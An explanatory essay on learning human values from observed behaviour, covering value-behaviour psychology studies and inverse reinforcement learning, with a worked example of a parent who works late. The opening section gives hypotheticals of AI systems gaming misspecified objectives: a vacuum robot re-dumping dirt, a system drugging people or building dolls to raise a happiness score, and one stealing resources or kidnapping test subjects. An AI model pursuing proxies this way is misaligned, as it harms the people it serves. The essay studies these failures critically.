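# Learning human values from observed behaviour, and the risk of learning proxies instead

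## The idea of teaching values through examples of action

Value learning is the attempt to give a machine human values by having it infer them from evidence instead of programming them in. The evidence can be answers to questions, ratings of outcomes, or records of what people did. With records of actions, the hope is that the machine can infer values from patterns in behaviour. For example, people visit ageing parents, pay for their children's schooling and step back from the edge of a railway platform. A system that observes enough of these actions might infer that family and safety matter, even though nobody has defined either word for it.

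A system that learns values from people's actions can instead learn something else that fits the same actions. Researchers accept that risk partly because of what happens when people try to write the values down.

### Why not write the values down

AI is usually built on what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. This works for Go, where the rules define winning. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that it fails outside such settings, because there is very little chance that anyone can completely and correctly specify what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The best plan under that objective is to dump the dirt back on the floor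 and clean it up again.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes cases with higher stakes. In one, someone tells a very capable system to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. The system could steal the resources it needs, or kidnap people as test subjects, without violating the instruction.

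Adding the missing conditions one at a time doesn't fix the underlying objective. Soares illustrates this with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged was flawed: train a simple program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then have a more intelligent system bring about whatever the program scores highly. The easiest way to get a high score is to build an enormous number of happy-looking animatronic dolls. If the designers insist on real humans, the system has reason to drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it has reason to manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. The objective is still a count of happy-looking things, which doesn't measure whether those things have any moral worth. The count works well enough in ordinary life, where nearly everything that looks like a happy person is one, but a strong search for the highest count leads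 to situations where that is no longer true.

This difficulty arises in ordinary tasks such as driving, not only with imaginary superintelligent machines. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, room for pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. To specify this trade-off, an engineer has to put an exact weight on each item. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could supply the weights. They suggest that what drivers really pursue is "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English, but nobody knows how to compute it from the positions of cars on a road.

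Asking people doesn't get around this. Soares points out that the people who operate a system may have poor introspective access to their own goals. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that surveys of values need so much human moderation that they are limited in scale. People also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, which few households would think to rule out in advance.

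### Why actions might do better

Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, yet a program can learn to do it from labelled pictures, so perhaps a program could learn values in the same way. In the version Soares examines most closely, the training data are outcomes that somebody has to rate. Actions take less work to collect, because a person's choice of one thing over another is already a sort of label, and people make choices all day without a researcher asking them to.

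Russell uses "behaviour" in a sense "broadly construed" to include inaction, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as well as choices, which makes the supply of evidence about human values even larger. For example, long after the people who paid for a wheelchair ramp are gone, the ramp is still evidence of what they cared about.

Sarma and Hay reproduce an early version of Russell's proposal, which sets out three principles for machine design. The machine's purpose is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it must be able to learn about them by observing human choices. The uncertainty matters as much as the observation, because a machine that treats its first guess as final has no reason to keep observing people, and the guess becomes another fixed objective.

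Newborns lack the detailed, culturally informed preferences of adults, and Russell thinks it likely that people acquire some of these by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them. If he is right, one kind of learner does learn values from examples. This is weak support for machines learning values this way, because Russell offers the idea as a conjecture and because children have an inborn reward system, which a computer program has only if somebody builds one.

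### A parent who works late

Suppose a parent of two young children works late four evenings out of five, and her calendar shows this pattern over many months. She wants a software assistant to run the calendar, and its developers plan to train it on that record. What can the assistant learn about her values from the record?

An employee who regularly works late may be ambitious and want a senior post. She may be doing it for her children, because the overtime pays the mortgage and builds up savings. She may be afraid of a manager who makes life hard for anyone who leaves at five. Or she may have started during a busy spring two years ago and never stopped. Ambition and care for her family's security are values. Her fear also reflects some value, perhaps only that of keeping her job, but in that case she works late because of the manager. If it is a habit, it may not reflect any value she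 holds now.

The difference between these motives does not matter to an assistant that only has to predict where she will be next Tuesday. It matters if her salary rises by as much as the overtime used to bring in. If she was working late for her family's security, she should probably spend those evenings with her family again, but not if she was working for the senior post. If she stayed because of her manager, the pay rise changes little, and she would welcome a way out. If it was habit, she may carry on as before and be grateful to anyone who points out that she does not have to.

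A *value* is something, such as family or safety, that a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge actions and outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt a similar definition, "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". Values in this sense are facts about a person's psychology, whether or not the person is right to hold them. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) also treats values as psychological facts in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

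A *preference* is narrower than a value. It ranks one option over another, such as staying tonight over going home. De Font-Reaulx lets readers use the two words interchangeably, and Russell uses "values" in the version of his principles that Sarma and Hay quote but "preferences" in his later essay. The distinction matters because one preference can result from several values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability and must choose between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2 (scores are costs, so closer to zero is better). The driver gives efficiency twice the weight, which brings the totals to −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. The driver therefore takes the highway even though the city route is more efficient, and an observer who inferred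 the driver's top value from that choice alone would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability.

Knowing the value behind a preference is also useful in practice. In an example that Sarma and Hay take from negotiation theory, one friend wants Indian food because they like spice, and the other wants Italian because they like noodles. A helper who knows these reasons, and not just the preferences, can resolve the conflict by suggesting a Thai restaurant.

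An action that expresses a value is a *manifestation* of it (psychologists say "instantiation"). The parent's late evenings are manifestations of care for her family only if that is why she stays, though her calendar looks the same either way. Which value an action manifests also depends on the person's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes a man named Ben who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can.

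A *proxy* is something that accompanies a value in the observed cases but may not in others. If the parent works for her family's security, then her hours at the office are a proxy for it, because longer hours make the family more secure as long as they depend on her overtime pay. After the pay rise, they no longer depend on it. A case like this is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs from the cases a system was trained on, and a system that learned the proxy can start to behave differently from one that learned the value.

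### Two routes from examples to conduct

Both ways of using the parent's calendar start from *demonstrations*, which are recorded actions, or series of actions, given to a learning system as examples. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the word only for data that pair each situation with the action taken in it. Here, one entry might pair "Tuesday, five o'clock, report due Thursday" with "stays."

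The first route goes through an explicit value. The system looks for a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to situations or actions, standing for how good they are to the agent. Abbeel and Ng write it as a weighted sum,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of a situation s and w holds the weight on each. For the parent the features might be money earned, time with the children, progress towards promotion and trouble with the manager. The system searches for weights under which her behaviour makes sense, a procedure known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and then plans her evenings by those weights. After the pay rise it can recalculate. A large weight on money for the family may no longer justify the overtime, now that the salary alone brings in as much.

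In the second route, the system learns a *policy*, a rule for what an agent does in each situation, directly from the entries in the calendar. In Abbeel and Ng's version, a policy gives probabilities, so a very crude one for the parent would be to stay late with probability 0.8 on any working day. A better one would take account of deadlines and school holidays. The system does not have to represent why she stays. Its developers train it to act as she acted and hope that it also picks up what she cares about. A present-day form of this route is fine-tuning a language model on examples of good conduct, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of such examples.

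The same split exists when engineers program a task by hand, since they can specify either the steps or the goal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the goal is often easier to state, though even putting a peg in a hole takes a complicated reward function if the robot sees only camera pixels. Research on machine ethics calls the two kinds of system implicit and explicit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implicit systems as those that acquire aligned behaviour through imitation or teaching, and explicit systems as those that put values or principles into a form they can use to evaluate actions.

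The main argument for learning the reward function explicitly is that it transfers to new situations. Abbeel and Ng note that reinforcement learning presumes the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. A car that retraced an expert's path down a highway would soon hit something because the traffic is different each time, but the reasons for keeping its distance stay the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also object that nobody can explain behaviour learned by imitation in terms of the ethical principles underlying it.

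Imitation is attractive because it assumes little. Inferring values explicitly requires a list of candidate features and a theory of how the parent's values lead to her actions. If the list omits the manager, the system has to attribute her late evenings to something on the list, such as ambition or money. A system that copies her behaviour needs no explicit explanation of it, so it avoids this error, though it could still learn a wrong explanation implicitly.

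The routes are less distinct than this suggests. Abbeel and Ng do infer reward functions, but their goal is a policy that performs about as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, and they do not require the system to recover that function. This goal is reasonable for driving, but it is less clearly enough for someone who hopes to teach a system a value. It raises the question of when a system that reproduces the actions also has the value, and the whole approach depends on the answer.

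Being able to state a value is not enough to have it. Soares observes that people know what sex was "for" in evolutionary terms and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, the assistant could accurately model the parent's reasons and still fill her calendar by frequency. A more useful test is whether the system's choices still serve the value when the proxies no longer match it, as happens after the pay rise.

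Developers cannot run that test by checking predictions against more of the same data. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program built to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did extremely well, even on pictures its makers had held back from training, but performed poorly on new ones. The photographs without tanks came from a sunny day and those with tanks from a cloudy one, and the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark. Whether or not it ever happened, the same problem arises with the calendar. If the developers hold back the parent's last ten weeks and the assistant predicts them well, they still don't know which motive, if any, it has picked up, because ambition, security, fear and habit all predict the same ten weeks.

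## How values show up in what people do

Four motives fit the parent's calendar equally well, but across people in general, actions might still reveal a good deal about values. If people who care more about safety act in recognisably safer ways, an algorithm could use a large record of actions to learn how much people value safety, but if they mostly do not, a better algorithm will not help. Psychologists have studied this connection for decades, usually by asking people what matters to them and what they do, then comparing the answers.

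### Schwartz's circle

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It arranges values in a circle, which the original 1992 version divides into ten values and a 2012 refinement divides into 19. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing one usually hinders the other. Openness to change (for example, independence and excitement) is opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence towards people one is close to, and concern for everyone else and for nature). *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) points out that Schwartz regards the boundaries between neighbouring values as arbitrary, and that researchers can divide the circle into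 more or fewer values.

Neither "family" nor "safety" is a single piece. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, list all 19 values with acts that earlier researchers took to express them. These are the ones closest to family, safety and the parent's possible motives:

| Value | Goal | Example of an act |
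|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | The welfare of family and friends | Looking after a sick relative |
| Benevolence-dependability | Being someone family and friends can rely on | Keeping a promise to them |
| Tradition | Keeping up family, cultural or religious customs | Celebrating a religious holiday |
| Personal security | Safety in one's immediate surroundings | Not walking alone on a dark street at night |
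| Societal security | A safe and stable society | Voicing concern about terrorism or war |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Working extra hard to impress the boss |
| Interpersonal conformity | Not upsetting or harming other people | Avoiding an argument |

Schwartz's older, longer list of specific values also includes "family security", which he groups with security rather than benevolence. A developer who wants a system to learn that "family matters" therefore has to decide which of several values to look for, and they don't all show up in the same actions.

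According to the theory, no single act can serve two opposing values, yet most people hold both sides of each opposition to some degree. To make sense of this, Skimina and colleagues separate value traits from value states. A *value trait* is how important a value is to a person in general. A *value state* is how important it is to them at one moment, as a guide to what they are doing. Someone with a strong benevolence trait responds quickly when a situation calls for benevolence, but does not act benevolently all day. The parent could hold both achievement and benevolence as strong traits and express one in a meeting and the other at bedtime. Skimina and colleagues propose a model for others to test, in which cues in a situation activate a value state, the strength of the state depends on the trait, and the state then motivates the act. The developers of the parent's assistant want to know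 her traits, since these would carry over to a new situation, but each calendar entry comes from her value state that afternoon.

### A year of everyday acts

Skimina and colleagues began with traits. In Poland, 703 people reported how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to visiting a casino. Two weeks later, they read 57 short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how much they resembled each one. The list of activities came from a general inventory, whereas researchers usually pick acts that seem likely to express a particular value. This makes the list more like the raw record a learning system would get.

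Most of the correlations were weak. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The largest was 0.37, between tradition and listening to religious programmes. Buying books correlated at 0.32 with freedom of thought, and no other value had a correlation above 0.30. Caring for family and friends had its highest correlations with writing poetry (0.12) and using public transport (0.11). Its correlation with cooking a meal was only 0.04. For personal security, the ten strongest correlations were all negative. People who valued their own safety more were slightly less inclined to read poetry, perform music in public, go running or go boating. Skimina and colleagues suggest that some of these acts carry a risk of embarrassment or injury.

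A single act has many causes besides values, and some of these cancel out when researchers add several acts together. Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, reversing the sign of those that correlated negatively. The correlations between the values and the combined acts ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. The correlation for personal security was 0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 10% for the mean correlation and 8% for personal security.

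Even these figures are probably too high, because Skimina and colleagues chose the ten acts and tested them on the same people. As a rough calculation, two unrelated measures in a sample of 703 people will typically show a chance correlation of around 0.04 in one direction or the other. The ten largest of 209 such correlations would average about 0.09. If the ten acts were also unrelated to each other, their total would correlate with the value at about 0.09 × √10, or 0.28, by chance alone. Real acts overlap (people who read poetry also go to exhibitions), which would usually lower that number. The ten acts for personal security averaged 0.15 each, so they probably reflect a real relationship. But the ten for benevolence-caring averaged only 0.11, not much above chance, and their combined correlation was still 0.31. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and testing them in the other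 half would have avoided this problem.

The study may also understate the connection between values and behaviour, because its inventory has few acts from work or education and none about cooperating or quarrelling with other people, where benevolence and achievement would mostly appear. Skimina and colleagues found no noticeable behavioural pattern for nine of the 19 values, including personal security and both kinds of benevolence. They attribute much of this to the missing acts, but I doubt that they are the whole explanation.

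In one study, Bardi and Schwartz picked acts specifically to express each value, but benevolence and security still had weaker links to behaviour than stimulation, tradition and hedonism did.

All of these numbers compare one self-report with another. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values correlate more strongly with the behaviour people report than with their actual behaviour or with what others report about them, because people like to appear consistent. The two-week gap between the Polish questionnaires reduces this effect but can't remove it.

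An average over everyone can also hide a stronger link between values and behaviour in some people. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found stronger correlations among people to whom a value mattered a lot than among those to whom it mattered little. This held even for behaviour that circumstances tightly constrain, such as spending on clothes and shoes. The behaviour was again self-reported. If the pattern holds for real actions, developers could learn more about safety from people who care deeply about it than from a random sample, but they would first need a way to identify those people without relying on their actions.

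### Values in the moment

Skimina and colleagues studied value states by having 374 people, mostly young women, install an app that prompted them at seven random times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, marked whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it.

Participants in the study by Skimina and colleagues reported 13,873 acts and described 4,254 of them, nearly a third, as imposed by another person or by circumstances. The researchers excluded these, assuming that they did not reflect a person's true values. Further cleaning left 9,416 acts. A calendar doesn't show which acts were imposed, so the parent's assistant would learn from the evenings her manager chose for her as if she had chosen them herself.

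For each value, the researchers then picked out the acts during which people had rated it unusually important. Among these pairings of value and act, helping people they cared about made up 36% of those for cleaning and laundry, and 27% of those for cooking. Avoiding danger made up 44% of those for travelling by car, bus, train or plane.

Cooking often goes with caring in the moment, but how often people cook in a year is almost unrelated to how much they value caring. Skimina and colleagues explain this difference with the example of saying grace. Anyone can do it, but only religious people want to, so its frequency separates people who value tradition from people who don't. Cooking separates people much less well, because those who care little about their families also cook to feed themselves. This is a problem for learning values from frequencies, since many of the most ordinary expressions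 of a value are things that nearly everyone does, whatever their values.

The travel result has a different problem, which is the direction of causation. Few people board a tram to avoid danger. More likely, being in traffic makes them think about danger, and Skimina and colleagues accept that an activity can trigger a value state as well as result from one. A system that learned "people who want to be safe travel by car" from these data would have the causation backwards.

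Most activities also had more than one value behind them, with participants naming at least two as highly important in 14 of the 17 most common categories. For work, 21% of the strong links were to doing what someone else expected, 15% to being better than others, 7% to avoiding danger and 6% to helping people they cared about. That list includes most of the parent's possible motives. Oddly, the largest share, 36%, was to helping strangers, and Skimina and colleagues suspect that participants partly took the question to mean doing what was expected of them. Similarly, people linked "gain some advantage for yourself", which was supposed to measure power, to eating and sleeping. Two of the nine questions therefore seem to have measured something other than what was intended, even though asking people directly about their values as they act is about as good as this kind of evidence gets.

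### From values to examples and back

Teaching a value through examples also requires deciding which actions are examples of it. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered, including who was there and what they did. The study covered 23 values, and each person answered for four of them.

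People within each country differed so much that the national differences the researchers expected were hard to detect. At least half of the people who answered about a value gave the same example in only seven cases in Brazil and seven in Britain, and in none in India. The Indian answers were harder to interpret, partly because many participants were not writing in their first language. For family security, the only example to reach that threshold was supporting one's parents, which 16 of 30 Brazilians gave. Some Brazilians also mentioned electric fences, which makes sense in a country with a homicide rate 25 times Britain's. A collection of examples from Cardiff could easily include no electric fences, and a system trained on it would have no basis for connecting them with family security.

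Participants often gave the same word as an example of different values. They listed "support" under both family security and loyalty, and "work" under success, ambition and creativity. They may also have left out examples that seemed obvious. People in the dry Indian region where the study took place deal with water conservation every day, but they rarely mentioned it as an example of protecting the environment. Hanel and colleagues suggest that they took it for granted or saw it as a necessity.

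In a second study, Hanel and colleagues reversed the task by giving 677 people in Brazil and Britain short descriptions of actions and asking which of six values each action promoted, with "don't know" as a seventh option. They counted an action as correctly matched only if significantly more people chose the value it originally exemplified than chose the runner-up. Brazilians matched 94 of 138 actions and the British 110 of 137, with 86 matched by both groups. Participants could often match examples that hardly anyone in their own country had come up with. British participants, for instance, had seldom mentioned saving water but readily recognised it as protecting the environment.

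This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach values by example. People seem to share an understanding of which actions serve which values, and this understanding extends well beyond the examples they think of first. A system could in principle learn it from a varied enough set of examples.

The results were weaker for family security, where the British matched five of the six examples and the Brazilians only two. Some actions also meant different things in the two countries. For travelling, 84% of Brazilians chose pleasure and 75% of the British chose freedom. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom. Roccas and Sagiv write in *Personal values and behavior* that similar-looking behaviours may have different meanings in different cultures.

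The task was also easier than the one a learning system faces. The right answer was always among the six options, and the researchers had picked the other five at random. More importantly, participants had to say which value an action promotes, not which value led a particular person to do it. Almost anyone would agree that a parent's overtime pay promotes her family's security, but she may be working late for another reason.

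### What people think an action does

Whether a value leads to an action depends on what the person believes the action will do. Ponizovskiy and colleagues call a belief of this kind, such as "this car is safe", a value-instantiating belief. Their example is vaccination. In the general population, people who care more about their own safety may be more in favour of vaccines, because most people believe that vaccines protect them. Among people who believe that vaccines are dangerous, those who care most about safety may be the most opposed. If a system learned from the majority that getting vaccinated expresses concern for safety, it would conclude that a frightened refuser cares little about safety, when the opposite is true. (The refuser's belief is also false, which creates further difficulties for a learner.)

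Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with 1,724 people, most of them in the United States. In one part, participants considered sharing a ride with a stranger. Some read reviews calling the driver "extremely careful". Others read that he was young, kept stopping for energy drinks and seemed to have been partying before the trip. A control group learned only that his reviews were mostly positive with a few negative ones. The researchers measured participants' attitudes to the ride on a seven-point scale. They then estimated how those attitudes changed with each extra point of importance participants gave to personal security.

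For each additional point of concern for security, attitudes towards the ride rose by 0.22 with the careful driver and fell by 0.28 with the tired one. So the same value made people like the ride more or less depending on what they believed about the driver. In the control group, attitudes fell by 0.31, probably because people already think of riding with strangers as unsafe. Intentions followed this pattern less clearly. Concern for security strongly reduced people's intention to take the ride in the control group (−0.70) and with the tired driver (−0.56), but with the careful driver the effect was close to zero (0.03) rather than clearly positive.

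The other two parts of the experiment, about hiring an immigrant and enrolling in a training course, gave the predicted reversal for both attitudes and intentions. In the negative version of the hiring case, though, a former employee had accused the applicant of sexual harassment, which changes much more than one belief about fairness. All the situations were hypothetical, but participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the experiment gives better evidence about cause than the correlations do. The reversal also means that a weak correlation across a population can conceal strong effects in opposite directions if people disagree about what an action achieves.

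### When opposite values lead to the same act

Effects can also cancel when people agree about what an action does but want different things from it. Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues, in *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*, call an act *value-expressive* if it fits mainly one value or a group of compatible ones, and *value-ambivalent* if conflicting values can each motivate it. Working late may be value-ambivalent. Suppose half the people who stay late in an office want promotion and the other half want to provide for their families. Achievement and benevolence are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so in a survey of the office the two halves would push the correlations in opposite directions. Working late might then appear unrelated to either value, even though everyone who stayed did so because of something they value.

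Lönnqvist and colleagues tested the distinction on choices they could observe. They combined 41 samples, with a total of 1,289 people in China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank who had played games for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying the other. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Values, especially universalism, predicted who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and how much recipients returned in the trust game, but not how much the first player sent. That makes sense, since sending money can be either generous or a bet on getting more back, while a recipient who returns it has nothing more to gain. Values also did not predict behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other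 can reject it and leave both with nothing.

These results are some of the better evidence that values affect real choices. They also suggest that developers should consider which actions they collect data on, because a thousand records of money returned may reveal more about concern for others than many more records of money sent.

Even clearly helpful behaviour is an imperfect sign of caring about others. In data from 176,216 people in 78 countries, Joyal‐Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, found that concern for others generally went with more helpful behaviour and attitudes and fewer harmful ones, consistently across countries. Self-focused motives, such as a desire for power, tended to go with more helpful and more harmful behaviour and attitudes, although their link to helpfulness varied a lot between countries. So some people who help probably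 do so at least partly for themselves. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* reports a related pattern among 1,655 students who completed a standard measure of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. Those who chose prosocially scored higher on benevolence and universalism, as one would expect, but also on conformity.

Refraining from wrongdoing is just as ambiguous. In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues (2015) studied unethical attitudes and behaviour in 107,087 people, in the laboratory and in real life. Self-transcendence and conservation values were both associated with less unethical behaviour, but they inhibited different types of it. Someone who never cheats might care about the people it would hurt or might just care about following rules, and an observer could tell which only if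 the person faced a temptation where the two motives would lead to different choices.

People's behaviour also depends on what they think others value. In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *The added value of perceived values* (Mentser and Amit, 2024), players tended to cooperate more when they heard that their partner put self-transcendence values first. Across the research, people's beliefs about the other side's values helped predict their behaviour even after accounting for their own values. A further study indicated that these beliefs influenced behaviour by shaping what people expected their partner to choose, so a player who betrays a partner may value cooperation highly but expect to be betrayed.

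## Inferring values with a model of how people choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, which is the opposite direction from the questionnaire studies. This requires an assumption about how people's values affect their choices, because an action is evidence for a value only if people who hold that value are more likely to take it.

### From recorded choices to a reward

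The parent's developers would start by describing her working day as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions that unfold over time. It consists of the states she can be in (Tuesday, five o'clock, report due Thursday), the actions open to her in each state (stay or go home), and the probability of each next state given her current state and action. An ordinary planning problem also includes a reward function, which is used to find the best actions. In IRL the reward function is unknown and has to be inferred from her observed actions.

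The next ingredient is a *choice model*, the assumed link between what she values and what she does. The most common one is a noisy-choice rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward).

The system turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing each by the total over all the available actions. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. The number β (beta) controls how closely her choices follow the reward. If β is 0, she picks at random, and when β is large, she takes the best action almost every time. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), describe β as our confidence in a person's ability to choose high-value actions.

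In a decision with later consequences, the immediate reward is not enough. A parent who dislikes every late evening may still stay if enough of them will bring her a promotion, and a system that looked only at immediate rewards would conclude that she likes overtime. The rule therefore uses a quantity called Q:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next state is calculated assuming she chooses well from then on. For a one-off choice, Q is the immediate reward.

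To test a candidate reward function, the system works out Q for every state and action, uses the rule to get the probability of each recorded choice, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole record. It then searches for reward functions that make the record likely. This search is slow because the system must solve the planning problem again for each candidate.

To justify multiplying the probabilities, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and that her way of choosing stays the same over time and does not depend on what she did before. The second assumption is false if the parent stays late out of a habit left over from a busy spring.

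### Five evenings

Suppose the assistant considers only two reward functions. In the first, which its developers label "values career", overtime has reward 1 and going home has reward 0. In the second, "values time with family", these rewards are swapped. Each evening is a separate choice, β is 1, and the developers think the two reward functions are equally likely before they look at the calendar.

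Under "values career", the probability that she stays on a given evening is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, and the probability that she goes home is 0.27. Under "values time with family" these swap. The calendar shows four late evenings and one early one:

- "Values career" gives this record a probability of 0.73⁴ × 0.27, or about 0.077.
- "Values time with family" gives it 0.27⁴ × 0.73, or about 0.0038.

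Each late evening multiplies the odds in favour of "values career" by e, and each early evening divides them by e. Four late evenings and one early evening therefore give odds of e³, which is about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

The result depends heavily on β. The odds are exp(β × (late evenings − early evenings)), so the same five evenings give odds of about 4.5 to 1 if β is 0.5 and about 400 to 1 if β is 2. If the developers assumed she never chooses badly, both hypotheses would be ruled out, because each allows only one kind of evening and the week contains both.

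Prior beliefs matter less as the record gets longer. If the parent had told the developers that her family comes first, they might have started with odds of 9 to 1 for "values time with family". One week would still move them to about 2 to 1 for "values career", and a second week like it to about 45 to 1. That conclusion could be a serious mistake, because "values career" is only the developers' name for a reward function that favours overtime. Her calendar would support that function just as strongly if she were staying late to pay the mortgage.

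The system could also estimate the size of the reward instead of choosing between two fixed guesses. The parent stays four evenings out of five, and the rule gives exactly that rate when β times the difference in reward is ln 4, or 1.39. So the difference is 1.39 if β is 1, and 0.69 if β is 2. Her choices alone can't separate how much she cares from how consistently she acts on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) follows the common practice of fixing the noise level at 1, so the size of the estimated reward also reflects how consistent the choices are.

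That is harmless for predicting one person's choices, but it can mislead anyone who compares two people. A colleague might want the overtime just as much but stay only three evenings out of five because her childcare is unreliable. Her estimated reward for overtime would be 0.41, and she would seem to want it less than a third as much.

### Errors or hidden reasons

Economists were using the same rule long before computer scientists took up the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices dates from 1973, and Rust extended it in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time, an approach called dynamic discrete choice. IRL developed independently more than a decade later and ended up with nearly the same equations.

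The economists' derivation assumes a person who never makes a mistake and always takes the action with the highest total value. Each action's total is the sum of a value Q that the observer can model and a private component that only the person can see. If the private components are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale σ, the probability that she chooses a given action is proportional to exp(Q/σ). This is the noisy-choice rule with β equal to 1/σ.

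The same formula has two different meanings. For Ramachandran and Amir, the parent's one early evening is probably a lapse, and a helpful assistant might try to prevent the next one. For an economist, she probably had a good reason that the calendar doesn't show, such as a school play, and an assistant that kept her at the office would make her worse off. The odds are 20 to 1 under both readings, and we can't tell from the five evenings which is right.

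Some IRL methods instead interpret randomness as something the person wants for its own sake, but Rawat and Rust object that it is not clear why anyone would want that. They also describe work by Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive the rule by assuming that learning about one's options takes effort.

Researchers in the two fields also use the reward function for different purposes. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a system that behaves well, while economists want to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has observed yet. For example, Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied so little that economists could not tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate what they want, and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower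 tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Predicting the effect of the parent's pay rise is the same sort of problem on a much smaller scale.

Economists can sometimes check such predictions. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model using only the control group of a field experiment. The model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

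### Choosing among rewards that fit

More than one reward function usually fits the same behaviour, so every method needs a principle for picking one. The main versions of IRL differ mostly in which principle they use.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. The system looks for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest possible *margin*. Later researchers required a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from what the person did. This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. In the parent's mixed week, for example, neither staying nor leaving is clearly better. Rawat and Rust report the standard objection that real demonstrations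 are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the list of features always misses something the person cared about.

Abbeel and Ng model reward as a weighted sum of features, so a person's total reward depends only on how much of each feature she accumulates. If the assistant's plan gives the parent the same income, hours with her children and progress towards promotion as her own choices did, it gives her the same total reward, whatever her weights are. *Feature matching* therefore guarantees a plan as good as hers, even if no one knows what she values. The guarantee no longer applies once the pay rise makes her old totals the wrong target.

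Many plans can match the same totals. If the only feature is the number of late evenings, the assistant could have her stay late every Monday to Thursday, or pick four evenings at random. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues choose the most random plan that still matches, because anything more specific would assume something the data don't show. For the parent, this means a 0.8 chance of staying late on any evening, with no pattern across the week.

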